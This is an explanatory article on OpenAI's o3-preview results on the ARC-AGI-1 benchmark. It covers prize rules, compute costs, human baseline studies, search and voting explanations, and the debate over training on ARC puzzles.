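The grand prize in 2024 was $600,000 for the first team to reach 85%. o3-preview could not have won it. The prize depended on the private set, and ARC Prize had tested the model on the semi-private one. Entries had to run offline, using computing that Chollet and colleagues value at about $10, whereas even the smaller o3-preview run cost thousands of dollars. A winner also had to open-source its solution, and OpenAI kept its model secret. The competition had already closed on November 10.

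Chollet said ARC Prize would keep offering the grand prize until someone produced an efficient open-source solution that scored 85%. In 2025 ARC Prize moved the grand prize to the harder ARC-AGI-2, with a cost target of about $2.50 a task.

The public leaderboard offered no prize money, but it accepted commercial models if their runs stayed within the $10,000 limit that Berman had kept to. ARC Prize ruled that the 75.7% run was within the limit and gave it first place. The 87.5% run far exceeded the limit at any of the three prices.

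The smaller run's place on the leaderboard also depended on the price used. The $10,000 limit, as Interconnects quotes it, covered the public and semi-private tasks together. At the original o1 price, the two 6-sample runs cost about $8,700, which was under the limit. At the o3-pro price, they would cost about $11,600, slightly over it. After the March repricing, the semi-private run alone came to about $20,000. ARC Prize's leaderboard chart carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run, and the larger run was no longer on it. But the smaller one was still there at $200 a task, according to Ord. ARC Prize's current policy applies the $10,000 limit to each semi-private run separately, and at $2,680 the smaller run is well within it.

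Cost limits have become more important because extra compute can now raise a score. Chollet and colleagues had argued before the announcement that a score now reflects both a method and a compute budget. After o3-preview, ARC Prize required every reported result to include its cost. On that view, 75.7% and 87.5% are both correct scores for the same model, but neither is very informative unless its cost is also reported.

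### "A genuine breakthrough", but not AGI

Chollet had argued for years that language models could not do this, but in his report for ARC Prize he called the result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered before, and that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced these scores. He also told readers to expect costs to fall and to plan for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon.

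But he wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet", and repeated that passing ARC-AGI was never meant as proof of it. His main evidence was that the model still failed on some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it missed roughly 35 of them, or about 9% of the public set. ARC Prize published the model's attempts and asked outsiders to work out what the failures had in common. One of the puzzles it missed requires drawing lines between single blue squares and coloring blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

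## Did o3 reach human level?

In his report for ARC Prize, Chollet also described o3-preview as "arguably approaching human-level performance in the ARC-AGI domain". If human level means the average score of the people psychologists have paid to try these puzzles, he was too cautious, because the model scored well above that. If it means the score of a capable person who is paying attention, he was about right. ARC Prize reports that two people took the private set, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task.

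### Where the 85% target came from

ARC Prize explained on its website that it set the grand prize threshold at 85% because that was high enough to count the test as solved but left some room for flaws in the test. The figure looks like a measurement of human performance, and in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), Mitchell linked it to a study in which people averaged 84%, though she wasn't sure how the organizers had chosen it.

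For *Fast and flexible* (2021), Johnson, Vong and colleagues at New York University recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. After one tutorial puzzle, each person got 10 puzzles from a pool of 40 and drew the answers in an on-screen editor. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. On average, people solved 83.8% of the puzzles and spent about three minutes on each, and the most common score was 10 out of 10.

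But all 40 puzzles came from the public training set, which is mostly easy, and the researchers left out any with an output larger than 15 by 15 (225 cells). The average output in the public evaluation set is slightly larger than that. Wind's program from the 2020 contest solved 57.5% of these 40 puzzles, compared with 39% of the public evaluation set and 21% of the private one. Mitchell suspected that people would score below 84% on the harder sets.

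### A larger study

She was right. The same laboratory later tested people on all 800 public tasks, and *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The researchers recruited 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers, gave most of them five randomly chosen tasks each, and again allowed three attempts. About ten people tried each evaluation task, and the average score on those tasks was 64.2%.

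o3-preview had only two answers per test grid, so the fairest comparison is with people's first two attempts on the same set:

| Solver | Tasks | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker (Johnson and colleagues) | 40 easier training tasks | – | – | 83.8% |
| Average worker (LeGris and colleagues) | Public training | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Average worker (LeGris and colleagues) | Public evaluation | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
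| At least one of about ten workers | Public evaluation | 95.8% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | Public evaluation | – | 82.8% | – |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | Public evaluation | – | 91.5% | – |

The cheaper o3-preview run beat the average worker by more than 22 points, even though the workers knew their first answer was wrong before they tried again. About a quarter of the people in the evaluation study quit early. Even if they had solved every puzzle they skipped, the two-attempt average would have been 65.4%, far below the model's score.

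It is easy to cite the wrong human average. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, a blog post about the o3 announcement, puts the cheaper run's score of 75.7% on the semi-private set just below the Mechanical Turk average. Vahdati and colleagues give 76% as the average individual accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. Both seem to use the average for the training puzzles, which are easier.

The o3 that OpenAI later sold scored lower. In ARC Prize's tests, it got 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. Both scores are below the average worker's 60.2%, though the workers were given different puzzles.

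### Average people, good people and groups of people

Scores varied widely around the 64% average: 34% of people solved every puzzle they tried, and 17% solved none. If everyone had a 64% chance on every puzzle, about 11% would solve all five of theirs and fewer than 1% would solve none. (Some people tried fewer than five, which makes both extremes more likely.) Some workers may not have tried very hard. They received $10 whatever their score, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. LeGris and colleagues say that the average shows how paid online workers do at a particular rate of pay, and should not be read as a measure of what people are capable of.

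A motivated person can do much better. The blog post *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* reports that its writer solved all twelve puzzles he tried, usually seeing the rule within 5 to 10 seconds. He once came fourth in a major programming contest, so he is hardly typical. Twelve puzzles is also a small sample, and someone whose true success rate was 80% would solve all twelve about 7% of the time. ARC Prize's two testers are better evidence because they took all the private tasks, but there were only two of them.

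The highest human scores in the table are for groups. About ten people tried each evaluation puzzle, and for 98.8% of the puzzles at least one of them succeeded. ARC Prize uses a similar standard for ARC-AGI-2, where at least two people had to solve each task. Leaderboards such as the one in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* therefore show a "human panel" at 100%. LeGris and colleagues found that more than 90% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles were each solved by at least three people, so those puzzles would also meet the two-person standard.

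This kind of figure shows that people can solve the puzzles, but it is a poor guide to how well any one person would do. Suppose only one person in five can solve a puzzle. If ten people try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%, and the chance that at least two succeed is 62%. Most such puzzles would count as solvable by humans even though most people fail them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises the same problem with the selection of tasks for the second version.

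The group figure also follows a more generous rule than o3-preview's score. Ten people with three attempts each can submit up to 30 different answers, and the puzzle counts as solved if any of them is right. o3-preview had to reduce its 1,024 attempts to two answers. If a single correct attempt had been enough, its score of 91.5% could only have stayed the same or risen. A vote among ten people would be a fairer comparison, because it is closer to what o3-preview probably did.

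### Pictures and integers

People saw colored grids, while o3-preview got rows of integers. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* treats this as a handicap for the model, which has to reconstruct a two-dimensional pattern from a line of text. Bober-Irizar's *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* offers some support for this, reporting that o3-preview beat the average worker on small grids but did worse on the largest.

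But pictures would have been a much bigger handicap. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the released o3 on the simpler ConceptARC puzzles, both as text and as pictures, with one attempt at each. At medium effort it solved 77% from text and 6% from pictures, or 29% from pictures when it could also write and run Python. People solved 73% from pictures. Chollet did not intend ARC as a test of vision, so it seems reasonable to give each solver the format it handles best. But the resulting claim is only that the model reached human level on a text version of the puzzles.

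### Which kind of efficiency?

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task. It now estimates that o3-preview cost $26 a task in the smaller run, about five times as much, and $4,560 a task in the larger one, about 900 times as much. Human pay also varied between studies, with Johnson and colleagues paying 75 cents a puzzle and LeGris and colleagues paying $2.

Cost matters to anyone choosing between a person and a model, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. When OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 by 80%, the model did not become five times as intelligent. The cost comparison with people also reversed quickly. By early 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.88 a task.

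Chollet added that a person uses "mere cents in energy" on a puzzle. His report gives no energy figure for o3-preview, only a retail price, which also has to cover hardware and profit. The model very probably used far more energy than a person, especially in the larger run, but these figures cannot show how much more.

The model did rather well on time. The workers spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on evaluation puzzles, much of it coloring cells. For successful attempts, LeGris and colleagues estimated thinking time at 1 minute 37 seconds, counting only pauses of at least five seconds. o3-preview took 1.3 minutes per task in the smaller run and 13.8 minutes in the larger. But a company can shorten this time by running more attempts at once, so the time partly depends on how many machines it has.

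Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior knowledge and experience into account. ARC Prize repeats that definition in its guide to the test, yet its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the relationship between cost and performance "a key measure of efficiency". People are clearly more efficient when measured by the experience that can be counted. Everyone gets the same few example pairs, but the workers had practiced on one tutorial puzzle and o3-preview had trained on about 300. Nobody has a good way to compare a person's lifetime of seeing and handling objects with a model's training on enormous amounts of text. Experience is still the right measure for the question Chollet was asking in 2019, even though cost is much easier to report.

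### The easy puzzles it missed

With 1,024 samples, o3-preview solved 366 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize described the 34 it missed as straightforward for humans, and Chollet thought that failures on very easy tasks indicated "fundamental differences with human intelligence".

When o3 missed a puzzle after 1,024 attempts, some of those attempts may still have been right. Suppose OpenAI chose the answers by vote, and on some puzzle 20% of the attempts are right, but 40% agree on one wrong answer and 30% on another. The right answer will sometimes reach the top two by luck with six attempts, but almost never with 1,024. Extra attempts reduce the effect of random errors, but they also make a consistent error more likely to win the vote.

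Bober-Irizar found several misses in which o3-preview clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. People make such mistakes too. About a quarter of the workers' wrong answers on evaluation puzzles had the wrong height or width.

It is also unclear how easy the 34 puzzles were. Chollet's report gives no human success rates for them. Only 22 of the 400 puzzles in the set were solved by everyone who tried them, and 5 were solved by nobody. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) shows that some model or program could solve four of those five. It describes them as puzzles that 948 humans failed, but only about ten people tried each one. It also shows at least six puzzles that o3-preview missed in the larger run but another system solved.

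o3-preview's average score is better evidence of the level it reached than its failures are. A person who missed 34 of these 400 puzzles would be far above average, and nobody would conclude that they could not reason. The failures are more useful for judging whether the model works the way people do. People often correct themselves, and a second attempt raised the workers' average from 47.8% to 60.2%. A model whose most common answer to an easy puzzle is wrong across a thousand fresh attempts has a different kind of weakness.

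That difference may be shrinking. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compares the errors that people and later reasoning models made on puzzles from the public training set. Classifiers trained to tell the two kinds of error apart had less success with the stronger models.

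## Was the score a product of brute-force search?

The 75.7% score was mostly not a product of brute-force search. o3-preview made only six attempts at each puzzle in that run, too few for blind trial and error to succeed. Brute-force search better describes how it gained the other 11.8 points, which took about a thousand more attempts per puzzle. Some of the disagreement arises because people have used "search" to mean several quite different things.

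### Grids, programs and chains of thought

Searching through possible answers is hopeless. There are 10<sup>100</sup> possible 10 by 10 grids, so 1,024 random guesses would almost certainly all be wrong. Even for a 3 by 3 grid, they would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one.

Searching through programs in a small language works much better, as the contests before 2024 showed, because there are far fewer candidates and the example pairs eliminate nearly all of them. Wind's program tried every short chain of its grid operations without estimating which were promising, which is what people normally mean by brute force.

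A model like o3 writes chains of thought, and there are vastly more possible chains of thought than possible grids. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model could write about 10<sup>279,000</sup> different texts as long as an average o3-preview attempt. A thousand of them picked uniformly at random would all be gibberish. The thousand that o3-preview wrote for a puzzle were useful only because training had made sensible texts far more likely than gibberish.

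Mitchell changed her wording for roughly this reason. She had posted on Bluesky that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, she wrote that "brute-force" wasn't quite right, since the language model generates each chain of thought intelligently. She now preferred "heuristic search", in which an imperfect but useful guide determines what to try. AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, is one of her examples, because it used trained neural networks to select which lines of play to examine. She still objected to the amount of computation.

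### Did o3 search at all?

In his report for ARC Prize, Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while answering, perhaps the way DeepMind's AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves in a board game, spending most of its time on the promising branches. In o3, the branches would be lines of reasoning, and a second model would judge how promising each one was. Chollet regards a chain of thought that describes how to solve a puzzle as a program written in English, so he called this process program search guided by deep learning. He thought the search explained why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

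This was close to the hybrid he had been recommending, but he saw two important differences. A computer can run a Python program on the example pairs to see whether it works, but only another model can evaluate a program written in English, and its evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labeled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

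Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, thought o3 didn't need tree search. He argued that the simplest explanation was that OpenAI had scaled up the design and training of o1. On this view, o3 is a single language model that writes one text from beginning to end. It would have learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Lambert said the only evidence for tree search was hearsay, and admitted that he had wrongly believed o1 used it.

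The token counts support Lambert's account. In the expensive run, o3-preview used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, spread over 1,024 separate attempts, each short enough for one model to write as a single text. The total alone had made a branching search seem likely, since it was far too large for one text. In *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter wrote that o3 "definitely generates that tree" because nothing else could use so much computation, but later added a correction after hearing rumors that the model simply wrote a thousand separate chains and submitted the most frequent answer. The attempts were equally long in the cheaper run, so the extra money went to more attempts rather than a deeper tree.

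Each attempt could still have involved some tree search if the token count includes abandoned branches. A model can also do a lot of searching within a single text, for example by proposing a rule, finding that it fails on the third example and trying another. ARC Prize's report on the 2025 competition quotes such reasoning from later models, including a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution may break one of the puzzle's constraints and then looks for alternatives. If o3-preview worked like this, both Chollet's claim that it searched and Lambert's claim that it was just one model writing were right. Neither account describes brute force, because in both, training determines what the model tries.

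### How voting uses extra attempts

OpenAI has not published how it reduced 6 or 1,024 attempts to two answers. ARC Prize later said that OpenAI had told it to set a separate parameter for the number of samples, and that systems of this type combine samples by a vote or another form of consensus. Mitchell and Lambert both thought o3-preview's answers came from a vote.

If so, the value of extra attempts depends on the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Suppose that on some puzzle 30% of attempts produce the right grid, 20% produce one particular wrong grid, and the other 50% each produce a different wrong grid. The system submits the most common answer and breaks ties at random. With six attempts it succeeds only 54% of the time, because the right grid often appears just once or not at all. With 1,024 attempts, about 307 produce the right grid and 205 the repeated wrong one, so the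 vote almost never fails.

If the wrong grid is the more common one, a large vote is almost certain to choose it:

| Attempts | Chance of success if 30% are right and 20% share a wrong answer | Chance of success if 20% are right and 30% share a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 54% | 29% |
| 100 | 92% | 8% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Even in the right-hand column, six attempts do better than one, because a vote among six still filters out the scattered errors. With many more attempts, though, the chance of success falls.

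ARC's two-answer rule makes voting safer. With six attempts, the 54% rises to 67%. In the right-hand column, a large vote would put the right grid in second place, which is enough to count as correct. Under this rule, extra attempts do harm only when at least two wrong grids are more common than the right one.

The LessWrong commenter argued that if o3-preview needed 1,024 attempts to solve a puzzle, any single attempt must have been quite unlikely to be right. This could be true, because the right grid can win a vote even when only 1% of attempts produce it, as long as the wrong answers never repeat. At that rate, 1,024 attempts would include about ten copies of the right grid, while six attempts would include at least one only 6% of the time. But the table shows that six attempts can also easily fail on a puzzle where 30% of attempts are right. Telling these cases apart would require knowing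 how often each answer came up among the 1,024 attempts.

### The argument from "massive trialling"

Two researchers at Lab42, which ran the 2022 and 2023 contests, have made the most detailed case that search explains the score. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue as follows:

1. A small, fixed set of operations can express all the core knowledge that the puzzles assume. Solving a puzzle therefore means choosing some of these operations and combining them.
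2. The example pairs show whether a combination is right before the solver submits anything, so the solver can try as many combinations as it can afford.
3. o3 did this on a massive scale, which is why it cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.
4. Most problems in the physical world and in human life provide neither a fixed set of operations nor free trials.
5. The score is therefore due to knowledge and computing power, not intelligence, and this method cannot be a basis for AGI.

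The first step is true of many of the puzzles, since the 2020 search programs together solved about half of the private set. But Pfister and Jud also point out that Chollet's list of core knowledge is incomplete. Several puzzles use logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, which he doesn't mention, and it's unclear whether notions derived from the list, such as prime numbers, are allowed. If a developer has to keep adding operations as new puzzles require them, finding the right operations is part of the problem. o3-preview received rows of integers without a set of operations, and had to work out which ideas might apply.

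The second step describes the puzzles correctly, but o3-preview may not have been able to take full advantage of this. Greenblatt's and Berman's systems could run each candidate program on the examples, while o3, according to Chollet, could only reason in English about whether a rule fitted. Voting on the final answers doesn't check them against the examples, so a right answer that appeared once in a thousand attempts would probably lose. If OpenAI used a reliable checker, one right attempt would have been enough, and the 87.5% would look much more like the result of trial and error.

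The third step is the weakest. The paper mentions the cheaper run and its cost, but doesn't discuss the fact that it used only six attempts per puzzle. However OpenAI chose among the six, it could submit a right answer only if at least one of them was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>6</sup>. For a score of 75.7%, *p* must average at least

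**1 − (1 − 0.757)<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 0.21**

so at least about one attempt in five was right. The true figure was probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that all the puzzles were equally hard and that OpenAI never overlooked a right answer. For the 1,024-sample run, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.2%. Taken alone, the expensive run is consistent with a model that was almost always wrong, but the cheap run is not.

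Greenblatt's results show what large-scale trial and error with a weaker model looks like. GPT-4o needed about 8,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, and in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* he estimated that the same method would need about 2 million to reach 70%. A skeptical commenter on Redwood Research's blog replied that generating 5,000 programs was "less 'reasoning' and more luck". The commenter would have been persuaded by a score on hidden tasks that was competitive with people's and took fewer than 500 programs per puzzle. The six-sample run arguably met both conditions, although the hidden tasks were semi-private.

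Each of the six attempts was very long and might have tested many rules. If stating a rule and checking it against the examples takes 1,000 tokens, an attempt of 55,800 tokens has room for about 56 rules, and six attempts have room for about 335. A person would try far fewer, but Wind's program needed up to ten million candidates, and it solved 17% of the semi-private tasks.

Pfister and Jud's fourth step makes a good point about the test, because many real tasks don't allow trial and error. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine has already spoiled the drink, and a driver can't try several ways of taking a bend and keep the best one. A robot can practice in a simulation first, but only if somebody already knows the situation well enough to simulate it. Another commenter in *o3* compared chess with Go. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov by examining 200 million moves a second,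 but this approach failed in Go, where the possibilities multiply much faster. The commenter thought ARC was more like chess and the real world might be even harder to search than Go, but also pointed out that Deep Blue still won, and that a machine that beat people at science with more computation and less insight would still have beaten them.

This limitation would apply even if o3-preview had solved every puzzle on its first attempt, because a test that allows trials without penalty can't show how well a solver copes when it can't make them. Pfister and Jud therefore propose testing systems in unfamiliar simulated worlds, using each world only once. In one, the system would control a robot that has to build housing on Mars, and in another it would have an alien body in a universe with four dimensions. ARC-AGI-3 is a modest step in that direction, because wasted moves lower the score. ARC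 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model needed fewer moves than the human baseline to carry out a solution, so it was not relying on massive trial and error, at least in those games.

The conclusion is also stronger than the paper's definition of intelligence allows. The paper defines an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge, and says this is a matter of degree. By that standard, o3-preview's cost and enormous amount of training make its score less impressive than the same score from a cheaper system with less knowledge, but they don't show that intelligence played no part in it.

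### Does the cost curve look like brute force?

In his analysis for Forethought, Ord noted that the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models rose steadily only when the compute was multiplied again and again. He called this exponential growth in compute "the characteristic signature of brute force", since it often comes from simply repeating a basic approach. But he added that sophisticated methods sometimes need exponentially more compute too.

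To see what real brute force looks like, Ord turned to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Between about 20% and 80%, the success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts was multiplied by a fixed factor. OpenAI's chart for o1 had much the same shape. When o1 came out, ARC Prize had noticed that the chart also resembled Greenblatt's results with GPT-4o. So the shape of the curve is not enough to tell a good reasoner from a poor one that gets many tries. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because otherwise OpenAI would not have taken so long to develop it.

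The data on o3-preview are even more limited, with only two scores on the semi-private set. Ord also complained that nobody had tested o3 and o1 at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as the cheapest o1 run, and the larger one used more than a thousand times as much. Some unknown part of the improvement could therefore have come from the extra compute.

Ord first thought that o3 was probably better than o1 for the money, though it was hard to be sure. In April 2025, after ARC Prize had raised its cost estimates tenfold, he wrote that o3 was "barely above the o1 trend", and that training on ARC puzzles could easily account for the difference. ARC Prize has since lowered its estimates to near their original level, so his earlier, more favorable reading is now the better supported one.

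### The same score for less money

Later models have reached both of o3-preview's scores at far lower cost. The Gemini and Grok figures in this table come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), the GPT-5.2 figures from ARC Prize's announcement, which Willison quotes, and the Claude figures from Vahdati and colleagues. ARC Prize verified the Inkling result in July 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
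|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 48.5% | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
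| Inkling | July 2026 | 79.5% | $0.30 |

In January 2025, Ord's best guess was that AI systems would take years, but fewer than six, to score above 88% at the price of human labor. Claude Opus 4.6 did it in a little over a year, if the price of human labor is the $5 a task that ARC Prize had paid.

Cheaper hardware can explain very little of the fall in cost. Ord cites an estimate that a given amount of computation becomes about 1.4 times cheaper each year, while the cost of scoring at least 87.5% fell by a factor of about 2,400. Much of that fall depends on the price chosen for o3-preview. At $8 per million tokens, the later price of the released o3, the fall would be about 240-fold. At that price, the fall from o3-preview to Gemini 3 Pro for scores around 75% would be about fivefold instead of more than fiftyfold. The largest saving is at the top of the range, where o3-preview had needed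 1,024 attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6 cannot have worked that way, because $1.88 would buy 57 million tokens only if a million tokens cost about 3 cents. However the later models work, they don't need a thousand long attempts per puzzle to score 90%, so the puzzles never required that much search.

The amount of text a model writes is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle requires. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, according to ARC Prize, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens to find the solution, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Ninety-six tokens is a few sentences, enough to state a rule and perhaps check it once. ARC Prize notes that models in their higher reasoning modes write more even when the task doesn't call for it. This also weakens the inference from o3-preview's bill to massive trialling, since a model can run up a large bill on a puzzle that requires very little reasoning.

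The falling cost is weaker evidence about how o3-preview worked, because a later model may solve directly what an earlier one could only solve by trial and error. The later model may also have been trained on more puzzles of this kind, and if so, the cheaper scores partly reflect contamination.

Developers can also move the search into training. They can let an expensive model search at length, keep the reasoning that led to right answers, and train a cheaper model on it. Commenters in *o3* pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used its reasoning model R1 to help train V3, a cheaper conventional model. The cheaper model's price per puzzle doesn't include the cost of the earlier search. Under Chollet's 2019 definition, the developer has replaced computation, which isn't part of the formula, with experience, which counts against the system.

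## Was o3 tuned to the test?

OpenAI trained o3-preview on about 300 ARC puzzles, which the rules allowed, but nobody outside the company knows how much this helped. The training probably accounts for some of the score but not most of it. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% without any direct training on the puzzles, though it differed from o3-preview in other ways. A year after the announcement, ARC Prize came to believe that models were learning the public puzzles so thoroughly that the hidden ones were no longer a fair test.

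### What OpenAI disclosed

ARC Prize's chart of the results labeled o3 "tuned". In a note, ARC Prize explained that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set and had shared no more details. It added that it had not yet tested a version without this training, so it didn't know how much the training had contributed to the score. That statement was still in the note after ARC Prize revised its cost figures in December 2025, and ARC Prize seems never to have run the test.

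The public training set has 400 tasks, so 75% of it is 300. In April 2025, ARC Prize wrote instead that the training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could mean 750 of the 1,000 tasks. At least 350 of those would be evaluation tasks, which would make o3-preview's public scores almost worthless. But this is probably loose wording, since an OpenAI researcher also described the data as part of the public training set.

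Nobody mentioned the training during the broadcast. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, told viewers that every task requires distinct skills, because the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can learn new skills rather than repeat what it has memorized. An OpenAI presenter then called ARC "a benchmark that we've been targeting", according to Coconote's automatic transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. Altman quickly corrected this. The transcript is garbled at that point, but he seems to have said that OpenAI had done no specific work for the test.

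*o3, Oh My*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects further comments that OpenAI staff made on social media. Rhythm Garg wrote that the ARC puzzles were "a tiny fraction" of o3's training data, that OpenAI had used the same general model for all its o3 tests, and that it had not fine-tuned the final version further for particular subjects. When the technology executive Emmett Shear asked whether anyone had been thinking about ARC-like problems while designing the model, Garg said the team had not. His answer is hard to reconcile with the remark about targeting, unless the presenter only meant that OpenAI had long wanted a good score. Brandon McKinzie wrote the prompt, which asked the model to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid. He said he had just picked a format that looked clean.

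None of this shows how the model was trained on the puzzles. Its training text may have included each puzzle and its answer among billions of other documents, or it may have attempted each puzzle hundreds of times in reinforcement learning, which would teach it far more. Garg ruled out a special round of training at the end, but not reinforcement learning on ARC puzzles before that. Developers often train on part of a data set and hold back the rest to check progress, so the figure of 75% fits deliberate training on the puzzles slightly better than accidental inclusion.

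### The complaint and the replies

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, objected mainly to the impression the broadcast gave. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he wrote that an ordinary viewer might think the model had seen only a few sample items before taking the test, as a person would. He also complained that the charts left out the MIT group's results, which made the advance over the rest of the field look larger than it was. He accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules. But he wanted a score for the same model without the ARC training, and noted that Chollet had publicly agreed that this would have been the best thing to present. Marcus also quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a system close to AGI would not need training on any specific task.

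A LessWrong post, *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated*, went further. It called ARC a real test of general intelligence because almost nobody writes down how they solve such puzzles, so a model has to work out a method for itself. Training on the puzzles, it said, would make ARC "yet another test of memorizing rules". The post also argued that the training probably accounted for most of the score, since OpenAI would otherwise have published a result without it. This inference is weak because, if the puzzles were part of the model's general training, OpenAI may have had no version trained without them, and making one could have meant repeating much of that training.

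Readers replied that the training set exists for people to train on. As Mitchell notes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the organizers encourage this. One reader pointed out that the previous champion had trained only on ARC puzzles, including during the test, and nobody had called that cheating. Another said that people also need practice or a demonstration before they can do most valuable work.

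The author apologized for the accusation of cheating but defended a narrower point about the two ways people use ARC. Contest entrants fit a system to the training set, then test it on hidden tasks. People who compare commercial models usually want to know how well a general system handles puzzles that nobody prepared it for. o3-preview followed the contest procedure, but many people read its score as a measure of how well it would do without preparation.

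That seems right, but it's unclear how many other models were unprepared. The public puzzles have been online since 2019. *PotARCin* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 was reportedly trained on ARC-AGI-1 training data too, and that other leading models have probably had similar exposure. Later high scores therefore can't show what o3-preview would have scored without such training.

o3's 300 training puzzles were very few by the standards of the contests. The MIT and Cornell system had trained on 400,000 artificial puzzles, and it scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, 28 points below o3-preview's cheaper run. The comparison shows that practice alone doesn't produce a score of 75.7%, but practice may still have mattered a good deal, since a much larger model may learn more from each puzzle. Mowshowitz thought the small number of puzzles and the plain prompt were to o3's credit. He thought the test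 was at fault, because Chollet had tried and failed to make one that nobody could train for, which is extremely hard.

o3 also improved on tests that have nothing to do with colored grids. Its rating on the programming contest site Codeforces was 2,727, compared with 1,891 for o1, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the contests were recent ones the model had not seen. McAleese also described ARC and FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished math problems, as "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated". He was too confident about both. One of the two ARC scores he cited was on public tasks, and Marcus later complained that OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath data. But the programming result is good evidence that the model had become better at reasoning in general, which makes it unlikely that ARC practice explains the whole jump.

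### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the same 100 semi-private tasks, which is the closest thing to the missing experiment. The model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On medium it answered only 93 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so a complete run could have scored up to 60%.

The high setting produced no usable score. The model answered 37 tasks and got about 30 (82%) right, so its score on all 100 could have been from 30% to 93%. The 82% is misleading because faster answers were more often correct, and the unanswered tasks were ones the model also tended to miss at weaker settings. Knoop said repeated timeouts had used up a test budget of more than $50,000.

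In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus took this as a failure to reproduce the December result. He added that the released model was hardly better than MIT's November system, and arguably worse, since MIT had reported 61%. But that score was on the public evaluation tasks. On the semi-private set, the system MIT built with Cornell scored about five points lower than the released o3.

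Nor can anyone replicate a result with a different model. OpenAI gave ARC Prize a list of differences, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller and had a different architecture:

| | o3-preview | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Larger | Smaller, with a different architecture |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Compute while answering | More than OpenAI offers customers | Less |
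| Direct training on ARC | 75% of the public training set | None |
| Product tuning | Less | Tuned for chat and other products |

At its medium setting, the released model scored about 23 points lower than o3-preview did in its cheaper run. The released model's lack of ARC training could explain the drop, but so could other differences listed in the table.

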